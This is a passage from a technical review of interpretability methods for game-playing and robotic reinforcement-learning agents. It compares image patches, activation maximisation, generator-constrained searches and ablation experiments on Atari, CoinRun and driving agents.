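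Another first-layer filter in the same agent detects blinking objects, which in Seaquest include the submarine and the oxygen meter. A reader who saw only a still picture of either object would likely think the filter detects that object's shape.

Patches and synthetic images can be compared for the same units in the third layer. The synthetic image for one Rainbow unit contained blinking objects. The patches linked the blinking to an event in the game, since the unit responds most when the submarine is blinking and about to explode from lack of oxygen.

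For another Rainbow unit, the synthetic image was unclear, but the patches showed that the unit responds most when the submarine is near the water's surface. This is useful to detect because the submarine has to come up for oxygen. The waterline alone can't explain the result, since it appears in every frame and would produce the same response each time. But the patches don't show whether the unit needs both the submarine and the waterline, or would respond to any object at that height.

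### Grouping channels in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, the article on the CoinRun agent, used a version of the method that first looks for channels that are active together. They sampled a few thousand observations at long intervals and recorded the activations of a layer in a large table A, with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. They then approximated the table as a product of two smaller ones:

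$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of H is a direction (a fixed mixture of channels), and W records how much of each direction is present at each position. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Because no entry can be negative, NMF can build up the activations only by adding directions together.

Suppose three positions produce the responses (6, 2, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 4) in three channels. The first two channels rise together in the ratio 3 to 1, so the two directions (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are enough to describe all three responses. The first response is twice the first direction, the second is equal to it, and the third is four times the second direction.

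Hilton and colleagues then ranked positions by how strongly each direction was present and displayed the corresponding patches. They limited how many examples came from any one screen position to keep the selection varied. For the third convolutional layer, the receptive field formula gives patches of 24×24 pixels, or 14% of the agent's image.

They labelled 16 directions by hand. Some of the labels are simple, such as "coin" or "left edge of box". Others combine different things, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one label ends in a question mark. Most directions were close to single channels, so for this network NMF mainly selected the most relevant channels and did little to combine them.

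Hilton and colleagues developed a position-aware version because some labels combined unrelated objects. In CoinRun, the agent always appears in the centre of the image and the squares that show its speed are always in the top left corner, so a channel can detect one thing in the corner and something unrelated elsewhere. For each position on the screen, the position-aware version finds the observation with the strongest response there and displays its patch at that position, producing a mosaic laid out like the screen. It also limits how often the same observation can appear.

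For the coin feature, the left half of this mosaic is mostly blank, because coins never appear in the left half of the agent's view. The top left corner, however, contains white squares, which are how the marker for horizontal speed looks when the agent is running right at full speed. The feature responds strongly to these as well. An ordinary list of the strongest responses could have missed this, because coins would fill the whole list if the feature responded slightly more strongly to them than to the marker.

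The same channel can represent speed in the corner and a coin elsewhere because the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. The standard Atari network's fully connected layer does too, and Seaquest's oxygen meter also has a fixed place. A search that takes position into account would therefore be worth trying on Atari agents, particularly for third-layer units whose top patches seem to have little in common.

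### What the top patches leave out

The available patches depend on where the agent goes. Zahavy and colleagues' DQN agent never explored the bottom of the Seaquest screen, so no patch from its own play can show how its filters respond to a submarine on the sea floor. A random sample of observations can also miss rare events in places the agent does visit. An event that occurs in one observation out of 10,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,500. A partial remedy for Atari agents is to feed one agent the recorded observations of another, since nearly all agents in the Atari Zoo take the same kind of input.

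Ranking by the strongest response causes a different problem, which came up in a discussion of CoinRun in June 2021. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, described agents trained on levels with the coin always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The published agent of Hilton and colleagues did the same. The paper version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), uses this as an example of an agent that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong objective.

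jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the patch analysis on levels with a randomly placed coin. Several features now had many coins in their patches, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of context. They called the results somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton, the first author of the CoinRun article, replied in a comment that the method selects the most extreme examples, so coins may appear in most of a feature's patches even if the feature gives them only a small weight. He suspected the same of the article's "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature. All its patches contain buzzsaws, but in recordings of play the feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

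Suppose, for example, that a feature's response is 5 for a platform edge and rises by 1 if a coin is present. The recorded play contains 10,000 platform edges, 200 of them with a coin. The 200 strongest responses then all contain a coin, although the coin adds only a sixth of the response and 98% of the edges that activate the feature have no coin. Someone who saw only the top nine patches might well call the feature a coin detector. Looking at patches drawn at random from the middle of the response range would correct the mistake, as would comparing the average response with and without a coin.

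Even if a feature responds strongly in every frame with a coin, the coin may not be the cause. In the original game, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a feature that detects the wall can have coins in its patches. jbkjr and Langosco tracked the agent's value estimate through one attempt at a level where the coin had been moved. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right than in response to the coin, though they thought it plausible that the coin had some effect.

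Moving the coin separated it from the wall, which no collection of patches from the original game could do. An easier test for a single unit is to paint over the coin in a recorded frame, run the frame through the network again and see how far the response falls. The edited frame is slightly unrealistic, but the rest of the picture stays the same.

In theory, activation maximisation is better than image patches at separating what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If the wall has no effect on a unit, the gradient won't add a wall to the image. This is the usual argument for synthetic images in research on classifiers, and later experiments with human participants tested it.

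### Experiments with people

The experiments all concern classifiers of photographs, so they belong to the history of the two methods and are not evidence about agents.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared how well synthetic and natural images help a person predict what a channel of GoogLeNet responds to. Participants saw images that strongly excite the channel and others that excite it very little, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The synthetic images came from the method of Olah and colleagues, and the natural ones were whole photographs, not cut-out patches.

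The first experiment had 10 participants. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural images (± 2 percentage points, two standard errors) and 82% with synthetic images (± 4). They were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how much they saw:

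| Reference images | Correct with natural images | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly exciting image | 73% | about 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images | 91% | 72% |

Experts on such networks did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So inexperienced viewers and an unlucky choice of channels don't explain why synthetic images did poorly.

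One objection is that the test favours natural images, because the two photographs to choose between are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. This reply also applies to an agent playing its usual game, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out how the agent would react to something new.

This test doesn't isolate causes, because a photograph can resemble the reference images in ways that don't affect the channel. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked participants to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a channel. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites the channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that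 still excites the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's eyes, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the body.

The experiment divided 323 online participants among five conditions. Those who saw synthetic images chose correctly in 67–68% of trials. Those who saw natural photographs, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important part were correct in 66–67%. Participants who saw no reference images were correct in 60%, and always choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered would have been correct in 63%.

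Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did, on a task designed to measure their supposed advantage. The squares all had the same size and shape, so the task couldn't measure very precise causal knowledge. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced MACO, reused the task with 191 participants. It compared MACO with the method of Olah and colleagues and with no images, so it can't show whether MACO's images are better than photographs.

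Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the original task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones in every network they tested with both. They left out synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such images.

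They also made the task harder for two networks by replacing the most and least exciting photographs in the whole collection with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the channel's responses. Accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned what excites a channel most, but much less about how it behaves otherwise. Hilton described the same limitation for CoinRun, and it affects both methods. Nine patches from 2,500 recorded observations represent only the top 0.36%.

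The results could differ for agents in either direction. Researchers developed the synthetic images largely on GoogLeNet, whereas agents often produce images that nobody can interpret, which should widen the gap in favour of patches. But nine photographs of different scenes may share only the relevant feature, so a viewer can find it by elimination. Nine patches from Seaquest also share the water, the colours and often the submarine, which can make the relevant feature harder to pick out. A similar experiment with an Atari agent would be easy to run. Participants would see either patches or synthetic images for a unit and then choose which of two game frames activates it more.

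### The two methods side by side

The difference in computation between the two methods depends on how many units one examines. For image patches, a single pass over 2,500 observations gives the response maps of every filter in the network. Activation maximisation needs a separate search for each target, and each step runs the network forwards and then backwards. Examining the 64 third-layer filters of an Atari agent would take 1,280 steps in total at the 20 steps per search that Dai and colleagues used, or about 164,000 at the 2,560 that Olah and colleagues used. Both totals are small compared with training, which lasted 400 million frames for the Atari Zoo's A2C agents.

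| | Activation maximisation | Patches from recorded play |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Often unlike any real frame, and dependent on the regulariser | Always real, but cut out of its context |
| Coverage | Any possible input, including situations the agent never met; each search ends at one image | Only recorded situations, and usually only the strongest responses |
| Causal evidence | Follows what raises the response, but perhaps by a route the network doesn't use in play | Shows what was present during a strong response; separating causes from correlates requires editing the frame or the game |
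| Data needed | None beyond the trained network | A few thousand observations from play |
| Cost | One search per target, from 20 to thousands of steps | One forward pass per observation, shared by all filters |

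## Can the images be kept close to real states?

The images can largely be kept close to real states by limiting the search to frames that a second network, called a generator, can produce. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator after ordinary activation maximisation failed on their DQN agent. The resulting images look like the game and helped reveal serious flaws in two agents. But each image now depends on two networks, and it is hard to tell which one a given detail comes from.

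### Searching a code instead of pixels

The generator is based on a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a frame into a code of 100 numbers, and its decoder is trained to redraw the frame from that code. For each number, the encoder outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a distribution, and the program draws the number at random from that distribution. The decoder therefore learns to draw sensible frames for a region of codes, including many that don't correspond to any training frame.

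For each game, Rupprecht and colleagues recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played, with 10% of its moves replaced by random ones. Training a generator on these frames took about four hours on one graphics card. The search then works much like ordinary activation maximisation, except that the gradient goes one step further back, from the pixels to the code:

$$\nabla_c T = J^\top \nabla_s T$$

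Here T is the target, s is the frame, c is the code, and J records how much each pixel changes with each number in the code. Suppose some pattern of static would raise the agent's output, but no small change in the code produces any part of that pattern. Multiplying by Jᵀ then removes the pattern from the gradient, so the search can't add it to the image.

The search also has a penalty for moving the code away from typical values. For one number in the code, the penalty is

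$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

which is 0 at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 at μ = 3 and σ = 1. Without it, the search could reach codes for which the decoder never learned to draw anything, and the images could again look unlike the game.

### What the generator has to preserve

Rupprecht and colleagues trained the generator to minimise a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\, \mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(s), \qquad \eta = 10^{-3},\ \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

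𝓛ₚ helps preserve small details that affect the agent's choice. It is the squared difference between the original and the reconstructed frame, with more weight on pixels that a saliency map marks as important for that choice. An ordinary autoencoder weights all pixels equally. If the ball in Pong covers 4 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, leaving it out adds only 0.06% of the loss that the same error on every pixel would produce, so the loss can be low even when the ball is missing. If the ball receives 30% of the saliency, that share rises to 30%. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the submarine and nearby enemies.

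𝓛ₐ penalises any difference between the agent's outputs for the original frame and its outputs for the redrawn one. The KL term is the same penalty as in the search, applied to the codes of the training frames. It keeps these codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random code usually gives a reasonable frame and can serve as a starting point for the search.

To test the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play while seeing only redrawn frames. If the generator preserved everything the agent needs, the score would stay the same. They averaged the scores over 20 runs:

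| Frames the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Redrawn by a plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Redrawn, trained with 𝓛ₚ but not 𝓛ₐ | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Redrawn, trained with all three losses | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The full method restores the agent's original score in Pong, but in Q*bert the agent loses more than half of its score. The generator therefore leaves out or distorts something the agent uses in Q*bert, and synthetic images for that game may have the same fault. Atlantis is a weak test because the agent's score drops little even with the plain autoencoder.

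Adding 𝓛ₐ raised the Pong score from 4 to 14, but this loss only requires the agent's outputs to match on the original and redrawn frames. The decoder could achieve that by drawing the ball more accurately or by adding a faint pattern that moves the outputs in the right direction, and either could raise the score. Having a separately trained agent play on the same redrawn frames would partly test which happened, because a pattern tailored to one network should work less well on another.

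### Targets built from Q-values

One can use this search to maximise a single action's Q-value, but Rupprecht and colleagues also defined targets that combine the Q-values of all actions. The main ingredient is a soft maximum, a weighted average in which higher Q-values get more weight:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_\beta(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

The soft maximum returns a single number, unlike the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. The sharpness β controls how closely the result follows the highest value. A soft minimum works the same way but gives more weight to lower values. For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 3 and β = 1, the soft maximum is 2.76, the soft minimum is 1.24 and the spread between them is 1.52.

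The targets are then:

- T⁻ looks for bad situations by lowering the soft maximum, so that even the best action has a low value.
- T⁺ looks for good situations by raising the soft minimum, so that even the worst action has a high value.
- T± looks for critical situations by raising the spread, so that one action is much better than another.

The paper defines T⁺ as the soft minimum and T± as the spread, and describes the search as gradient descent, which would lower both when the aim is to raise them. Only T⁻ works as printed. The published images match the purposes listed above, so the sign presumably differs in the code.

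T± also avoids a problem with maximising a single Q-value, which is that the resulting image may mostly show what makes a situation good in general. If both Q-values in the example rise by 10, to 11 and 13, the soft maximum and soft minimum also rise by 10, so the spread is still 1.52. The search therefore does not favour features that raise every action's value equally.

In Kung Fu Master, T± produced a frame with enemies on both sides of a player in poor health, where the order of attack is critical. T⁺ produced a frame with many points to score, and T⁻ produced one with no enemies. In Name This Game, T± produced a frame with a diver near the pipe that refills the air supply. Rupprecht and colleagues also applied T± to a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic method. The images showed low oxygen or enemies close by, and were about as clear as those for DQN. However, if the target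 used ACKTR's action outputs, a large spread would mean a strong preference between actions, not a large difference in expected reward.

### Oxygen and pedestrians

The best-known result concerns a DQN agent in Seaquest. When Rupprecht and colleagues maximised the Q-value of each action in turn, many of the images showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action they chose. Because going up is the only sensible move with so little oxygen left, they inferred that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They then watched it play several times and found that it mainly died from suffocation rather than collisions.

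The recorded play confirms the flaw, but the images alone would be weaker evidence. An agent that doesn't surface probably spends a lot of time with little oxygen, so the generator may often show an empty meter even without a target. The Seaquest image for T⁻ also shows a submarine out of oxygen, so low oxygen appears both when the search raises Q-values and when it lowers them. Generating a few hundred frames from random codes would show how often the meter is low without a target.

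The images don't explain the flaw either. This agent's discount factor was 0.95. If it acted about 15 times a second, as is common for Atari agents, a reward five seconds away would count for about 2% of its value. The network might therefore detect the meter and still give surfacing and staying down nearly the same Q-value until very late.

For a visually richer task, Rupprecht and colleagues built a driving simulator and trained A2C agents to drive fast without hitting anyone. The images that maximised braking for one agent prominently showed cars and people. But one of three random samples showed an empty road, suggesting that the agent also braked for no reason.

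Rupprecht and colleagues trained another agent in a world where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. This agent received four frames in which each object's colour indicated its type, such as car or person. Of 16 images for T⁻, many showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent didn't recognise this danger. When they moved it to a world where pedestrians stepped into the road while looking at their phones, it ran the pedestrians over.

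The test in the new world is convincing evidence of the flaw. The missing pedestrians are weaker evidence, because the generator was trained on frames of the agent's own driving. If people almost never stepped in front of the car in those frames, the generator may be unable to produce such a scene. Even an agent that gave collisions a low value could then yield the same 16 images. Adding a person to the road in a recorded frame and checking the value output would show whether the agent rates such scenes low. This would be easy here because the frames consist of plain coloured regions.

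### New frames and reachable states

A generator would be of little use if it only returned its training frames. To measure novelty, Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated frame with the most similar training frame and counted the pixels that differed by more than 25%. On average, 25% of the pixels differed, and in 73% of the samples more than a fifth did. These figures apparently come from the driving simulator, since the description mentions road, buildings and sky. In a Seaquest example, the training frame that came closest on the target showed the submarine in a similar situation but the enemies in different places.

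So the generator does more than copy training frames. But a state is reachable only if some sequence of actions leads to it under the rules of the environment, and counting the pixels that differ from a training frame doesn't show whether such a sequence exists. A Pong frame with two balls would be new and look realistic, but the game can't produce it. Random static would score even higher on novelty, because most of its pixels differ from those in every training frame. The figures also lack a baseline, since a real frame from a new drive would differ from its nearest training frame too, and 25% can't be judged high or low without knowing by how much.

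Reachable states are even harder to generate when the agent's input is a stack of frames. *SAFE-RL* (2024) is about counterfactual inputs for driving agents, which are inputs changed slightly so that the agent chooses a different action. Its agent receives the current observation and the previous three, so a generator has to produce four images that are consistent with each other.

### What the generator hides and what it adds

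The agent's network remains just as sensitive to strange inputs when the search is limited to the generator's frames. In the constructed Pong example, static could raise a ball detector's response far more than the ball could. A generator that can only draw Pong frames would return a clean picture of the ball, with no sign that the unit responds to anything else. This is acceptable if the agent will only ever see ordinary Pong, but it is a drawback if the aim is to find out how the agent could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

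The generator can also add details that the agent ignores. For example, if the oxygen meter in the training frames is usually full soon after the submarine has been at the surface, a change in the code that moves the submarine up may also fill the meter. The image then shows both, even if the network responds only to the submarine. Patches from recorded play have the same weakness, and the same test works here, which is to paint over the meter and see whether the response changes.

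Rupprecht and colleagues' supplement shows four random samples for each of about 45 games. The images look reasonable even for games in which the DQN agent failed to learn a meaningful policy, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Image quality is therefore evidence about the generator, not the agent. As with ordinary activation maximisation, an untrained agent would be a useful control.

Earlier work on image classifiers met related problems with generators. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reports the most realistic images of its time, but its generator did not work equally well for classifiers with different designs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* calls it impossible to separate the contributions of the generator and the classifier. For agents, small edits and controls like the ones above can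 at least show whether a particular detail comes from the generator or the agent.

### Sequences for agents with memory

A single frame, or a stack of four, isn't enough to study an agent that remembers earlier observations, so Chiswick, Braun and colleagues set out to generate whole sequences of play. Lee Sharkey presented the project in a set of slides, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. The slides cite work from 2021, so the project dates from that year or later. A project write-up, *Saliency as causality*, is still marked as an unfinished draft.

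The difficulty is that an agent's actions affect what it sees next. If an agent presses a light switch, the action affects its visual units through the light in the room, not through connections in the network. Ordinary game software provides no gradients for tracing the units' response back to the action.

The team trained a recurrent network to simulate CoinRun, then ran the trained agent inside this simulator with the agent's weights fixed. At each step, the simulator renders an observation, the agent chooses an action and the simulator updates its state. A code determines how the sequence starts and unfolds. Because every part has a gradient, the search can adjust the code to change something the agent does or computes many steps later.

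To check that the simulator had learned the game and not just one agent's behaviour, the team replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a fixed rule that always jumped right. The simulated game remained roughly realistic in both cases.

They then searched for sequences with several different properties:

- a high or low value estimate throughout
- a higher or lower value estimate in the second half than in the first
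- a particular series of actions, such as moving steadily backwards
- a high or low activation of one unit in the agent's memory

No single-frame method can compare the two halves of the sequence. A sharp fall in the value estimate points to an unexpected failure, and the sequence shows what led up to it.

Most individual memory units were difficult to interpret even though their sequences looked like CoinRun, so realistic images don't by themselves make a unit's role clear. According to the draft, combinations of units gave more meaningful sequences, including some linked to buzzsaws and boxes. When the team replaced the activity for "buzzsaw" with the activity for "box", the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This test is promising because it involves predicting a change in behaviour, but the draft has no statistics for it yet.

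The simulator had clear limits. The team turned off CoinRun's background pictures to make the game easier to imitate, and simulated play sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin, which ends a real level. A model of this size seemed unable to simulate CaveFlyer, a game with more complicated dynamics, although the team didn't finish training one for it. The agent always took its most probable action in the simulation, so the sequences leave out anything it does only occasionally.

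### Later methods

Most later work on realistic synthetic images concerns classifiers. MACO uses no generator. It fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and changes only the phase of each wave, which determines where the light and dark bands fall. During the search, MACO also randomly crops the image and adds noise. In tests on a vision transformer, removing these two steps raised the target output from about 5 to nearly 12 but made the images less like photographs.

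One could use MACO on an Atari agent by taking the average frequency strengths from recorded frames. But fixing these strengths also fixes the total contrast of the image. For a unit that responds only to the ball in Pong, the clearest image would be a ball on a black screen, but the search would have to add contrast elsewhere to reach the fixed total. As with a generator, some of the picture would then have nothing to do with the unit.

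VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, instead uses real reference images. For a unit inside the network, these are the patches that activate it most. Suppose a channel's responses at three positions are (5, 1, 3) in the synthetic image and (2, 8, 4) in the reference. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, so the targets become (8, 2, 4). The strongest response should rise from 5 to 8 but remain at the first position. A residual network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's.

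Görgün and colleagues also weight the activations by their relevance to the target, so that grass behind many birds doesn't end up in the image for a beak detector. This could help in Seaquest, where water is in every frame. Matching by rank is less suited to games because it ignores position, so the oxygen meter could appear in the middle of the sea. The reference patches would also introduce the bias towards extreme examples that Hilton described for CoinRun.

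Diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, can generate more realistic images than earlier generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, produce an image that strongly activates chosen units of a classifier. Görgün and colleagues caution that diffusion models may add details of their own, the same problem that Rupprecht and colleagues' generator has. A model trained on general images would also have to reproduce a game screen accurately enough for an agent that depends on a ball one or two pixels wide.

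Some recent work combines agents with learned simulators for other purposes. *Look Back* (2026) trains a diffusion model to simulate Chrome Dino, a simple jumping game, and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It uses these predictions to train policies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) generates the course of events a user might have expected, to help explain what the agent did instead. Either simulator could in principle replace the one that Chiswick and colleagues built, provided gradients can pass through it.

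Another option is to change the environment's state instead of drawing frames. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the starting state to find ones that lead to unusual behaviour. The environment then produces everything that follows.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edit single objects in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their PPO agent receives a description of the objects around it instead of pixels, so they can add or remove a diamond precisely and draw the scene afterwards for human readers. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each state, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only one of them, or neither, and left out states in which the agent could have crafted a pickaxe itself. The version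 with both had the highest value estimate in 95.6% of cases, whereas random estimates would put it first in 25%.

This is clearer evidence about the value estimate than any synthetic image discussed so far, because the four versions differ only in the diamond and the pickaxe. However, a person has to think of each edit, so the method can't reveal situations that nobody considered. Edited states may also be unreachable. In another test, Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states, and some of the resulting combinations of tools and surroundings may never occur in play.

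## Does an image show what a unit does for the agent's behaviour?

A synthetic image is evidence about what excites a unit most. It doesn't show what the unit responds to in ordinary play, which takes recorded observations, or whether the agent depends on the unit. The usual test of dependence is ablation, which means switching the unit off, letting the agent play and measuring how much worse it does:

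$$\Delta_k = S - S_{-k}$$

Here S is the success rate of the intact agent and S₋ₖ is its success rate without unit k.

A synthetic image can accurately show what a unit detects even when the unit has no effect on the agent's actions. Suppose a hidden unit in an actor-critic agent responds to every enemy in play, and its synthetic image is a perfect picture of an enemy, but only the value output uses the unit. Removing the unit from the trained agent wouldn't change its actions, because the agent doesn't use the value output to choose them.

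The image isn't guaranteed to show even how the unit responds during play, because a theorem by Geirhos and colleagues implies that a unit's response to other images can't be determined from the ones that activate it most and least.

### A filter with an almost black image

To test directly whether an agent's behaviour depends on a channel, Dai and colleagues took the best agent from each training condition and set one convolutional channel at a time to zero. They tested each altered agent on 80 target positions for Fetch or 125 for Jaco, with clean camera images and again with random noise added.

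Switching off one first-layer filter in the Jaco agent trained with randomisation and joint readings cut the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%, or 11 fewer successes on 125 targets. The filter's synthetic image is almost black, which would suggest that the filter is dead.

Dai and colleagues don't say which test these two figures come from. Agents trained in this condition reached 99% of targets on average with clean images and 90% with noise, so the noisy test is more likely. But the best randomised Jaco agent without joint readings scored about 80% on clean images, so the figures might instead come from that agent. The size of the effect is uncertain too. If the test was the noisy one and ran once per target, chance could easily produce a difference of 5 percentage points.

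A useful filter could have a black image for at least two reasons. First, the filter may detect darkness. Suppose all of its 192 weights are −0.05 and its bias is 6. A black patch then gives a response of 6, a mid-grey patch 1.2 and a white patch 0, so the search is correct to return black. Second, the filter may respond to some real observations but not to the random noise from which the search starts. The gradient after the rectifier is then zero, so the search can't begin. Dividing that gradient by its length gives 0/0, and plotting software can display undefined pixels as black.

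If the filter does detect darkness, setting it to zero may exaggerate its importance. Such a filter is active across much of a dark scene, and later layers adjust to that constant input during training. Setting the filter to zero removes the constant input along with any information the filter carries. When Dai and colleagues tested the memory layer, they avoided this problem by holding it at its average value. Doing the same with the filter would show how much of the drop comes from lost information.

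Saliency maps can also fail to match behaviour. For agents trained without randomisation or joint readings, the maps for both robots strongly marked a distractor object, but the distractor badly affected the Jaco agent and not the Fetch agent. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods and checking their results against one another.

### Why removing one unit can change nothing

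Switching off single filters barely affected the Fetch agents. The agents may still depend on what those filters detect, because several filters may do the same job. Suppose two filters each output 1 when the ball is on the right, and the agent moves right if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either filter leaves a sum of 1, so the agent still moves right. Removing both leaves 0, so the agent no longer moves towards the ball.

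Testing groups of filters would reveal this, but the number of groups grows quickly, as Dai and colleagues point out. The second layer has 32 filters, which form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Testing every pair is feasible because, with 80 targets per pair and at most 20 time steps per attempt, it takes under 800,000 steps, or about 4% of the steps used to train one agent. Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical.

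Success rate is also a coarse measure for this task. A Fetch agent succeeds if the gripper comes within 10 cm of the ball, which can be anywhere in an area of 21 × 31 cm. A gripper that always moved to the middle of that area would be within range of about 48% of the possible ball positions. A filter could therefore improve the agent's aim by a few centimetres without affecting its success rate. Comparing the action probabilities before and after the ablation would detect such a change.

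An earlier version of the paper by Dai and colleagues reports one exception. In the Fetch agent trained with joint readings but without randomisation, removing a single first-layer filter raised the failure rate to 40%. They thought this filter was strongly, though not exclusively, involved in locating the ball. The remaining 60% success rate fits their reading, because a gripper that ignored the ball could do almost as well.

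Removing filters had more varied effects on the Jaco agents. Removing certain first-layer filters had a large effect, while removing second-layer filters usually had less. Dai and colleagues connect this with the synthetic images, which are more diverse in the first layer. But the first layer also has half as many filters, so removing one takes away a larger share of the layer, whatever the images look like.

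The researchers had expected randomisation to make an agent's filters more redundant, so that losing one would matter less. The earlier version of the paper concluded that it did. The revised version withdraws this conclusion and says that agents trained with randomisation perform better in noise to begin with. Some ablations improved performance, but only under conditions the agent hadn't trained on. A filter can therefore help in the training environment and do harm outside it, so its importance can't be captured by a single number.

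Another experiment shows that an agent can need a layer without needing that layer's trained weights. After training, Dai and colleagues reset one layer at a time to the weights it had earlier in training. In nearly all the agents, the memory layer could go back to its initial random weights with little loss. But the randomised agents did clearly worse when their memory was held constant, so they do need a working memory layer.

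### Removing buzzsaws from a CoinRun agent's view

The most convincing link between a unit's apparent meaning and an agent's behaviour comes from the CoinRun agent. The CoinRun team found the features with attribution, which measures how much each activation contributes to an output, and used image patches to help label them. Synthetic images for the layer concerned were featureless clouds and played no part in establishing the link.

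Let a be the activations of the layer and F the part of the network that computes the value estimate from them. The attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

This multiplies each activation by the average slope of the value estimate as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels. These products add up to the difference between the value estimate for the observation and the estimate when the whole layer is at zero. The team then applied the same factorisation as for patches to the attributions, so that it found features that contributed to the value estimate.

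Attribution alone can still mislead. Suppose the end of a level always has a coin and a long wall, and the value estimate should rise by 2% when they come into view. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate in the original game, but in the second case the wall appears to be a bad sign for the agent. The team offers this as its best guess at why some attributions had an unexpected sign.

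To test their reading of the features, the researchers edited the agent's weights so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature. If the feature is a direction v in the space of channels, the matrix that removes it is

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P, which has the same effect as applying P to that layer's input activations. For example, let v = (3, 1). The activations (6, 2) are twice v, so P turns them into (0, 0). The activations (2, 4) contain v once, and subtracting it leaves (−1, 3). In the actual network, the directions were close to single channels, so the edit did little more than disconnect one channel.

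The team made one version of the agent without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left. Each version, like the original, played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
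| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent ran into buzzsaws about 34 times as often, and its other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence because the label "buzzsaw" correctly predicted which failure would increase. A drop in the overall success rate would have shown only that the feature mattered in some way. Removing the enemy feature also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to detect some of them while they were moving left.

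The last row shows that the edit left the agent partly able to detect buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit one in 32.20% of levels. The edit increased collisions only about 39% as much as this did, so the agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The team tried repeating the procedure but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

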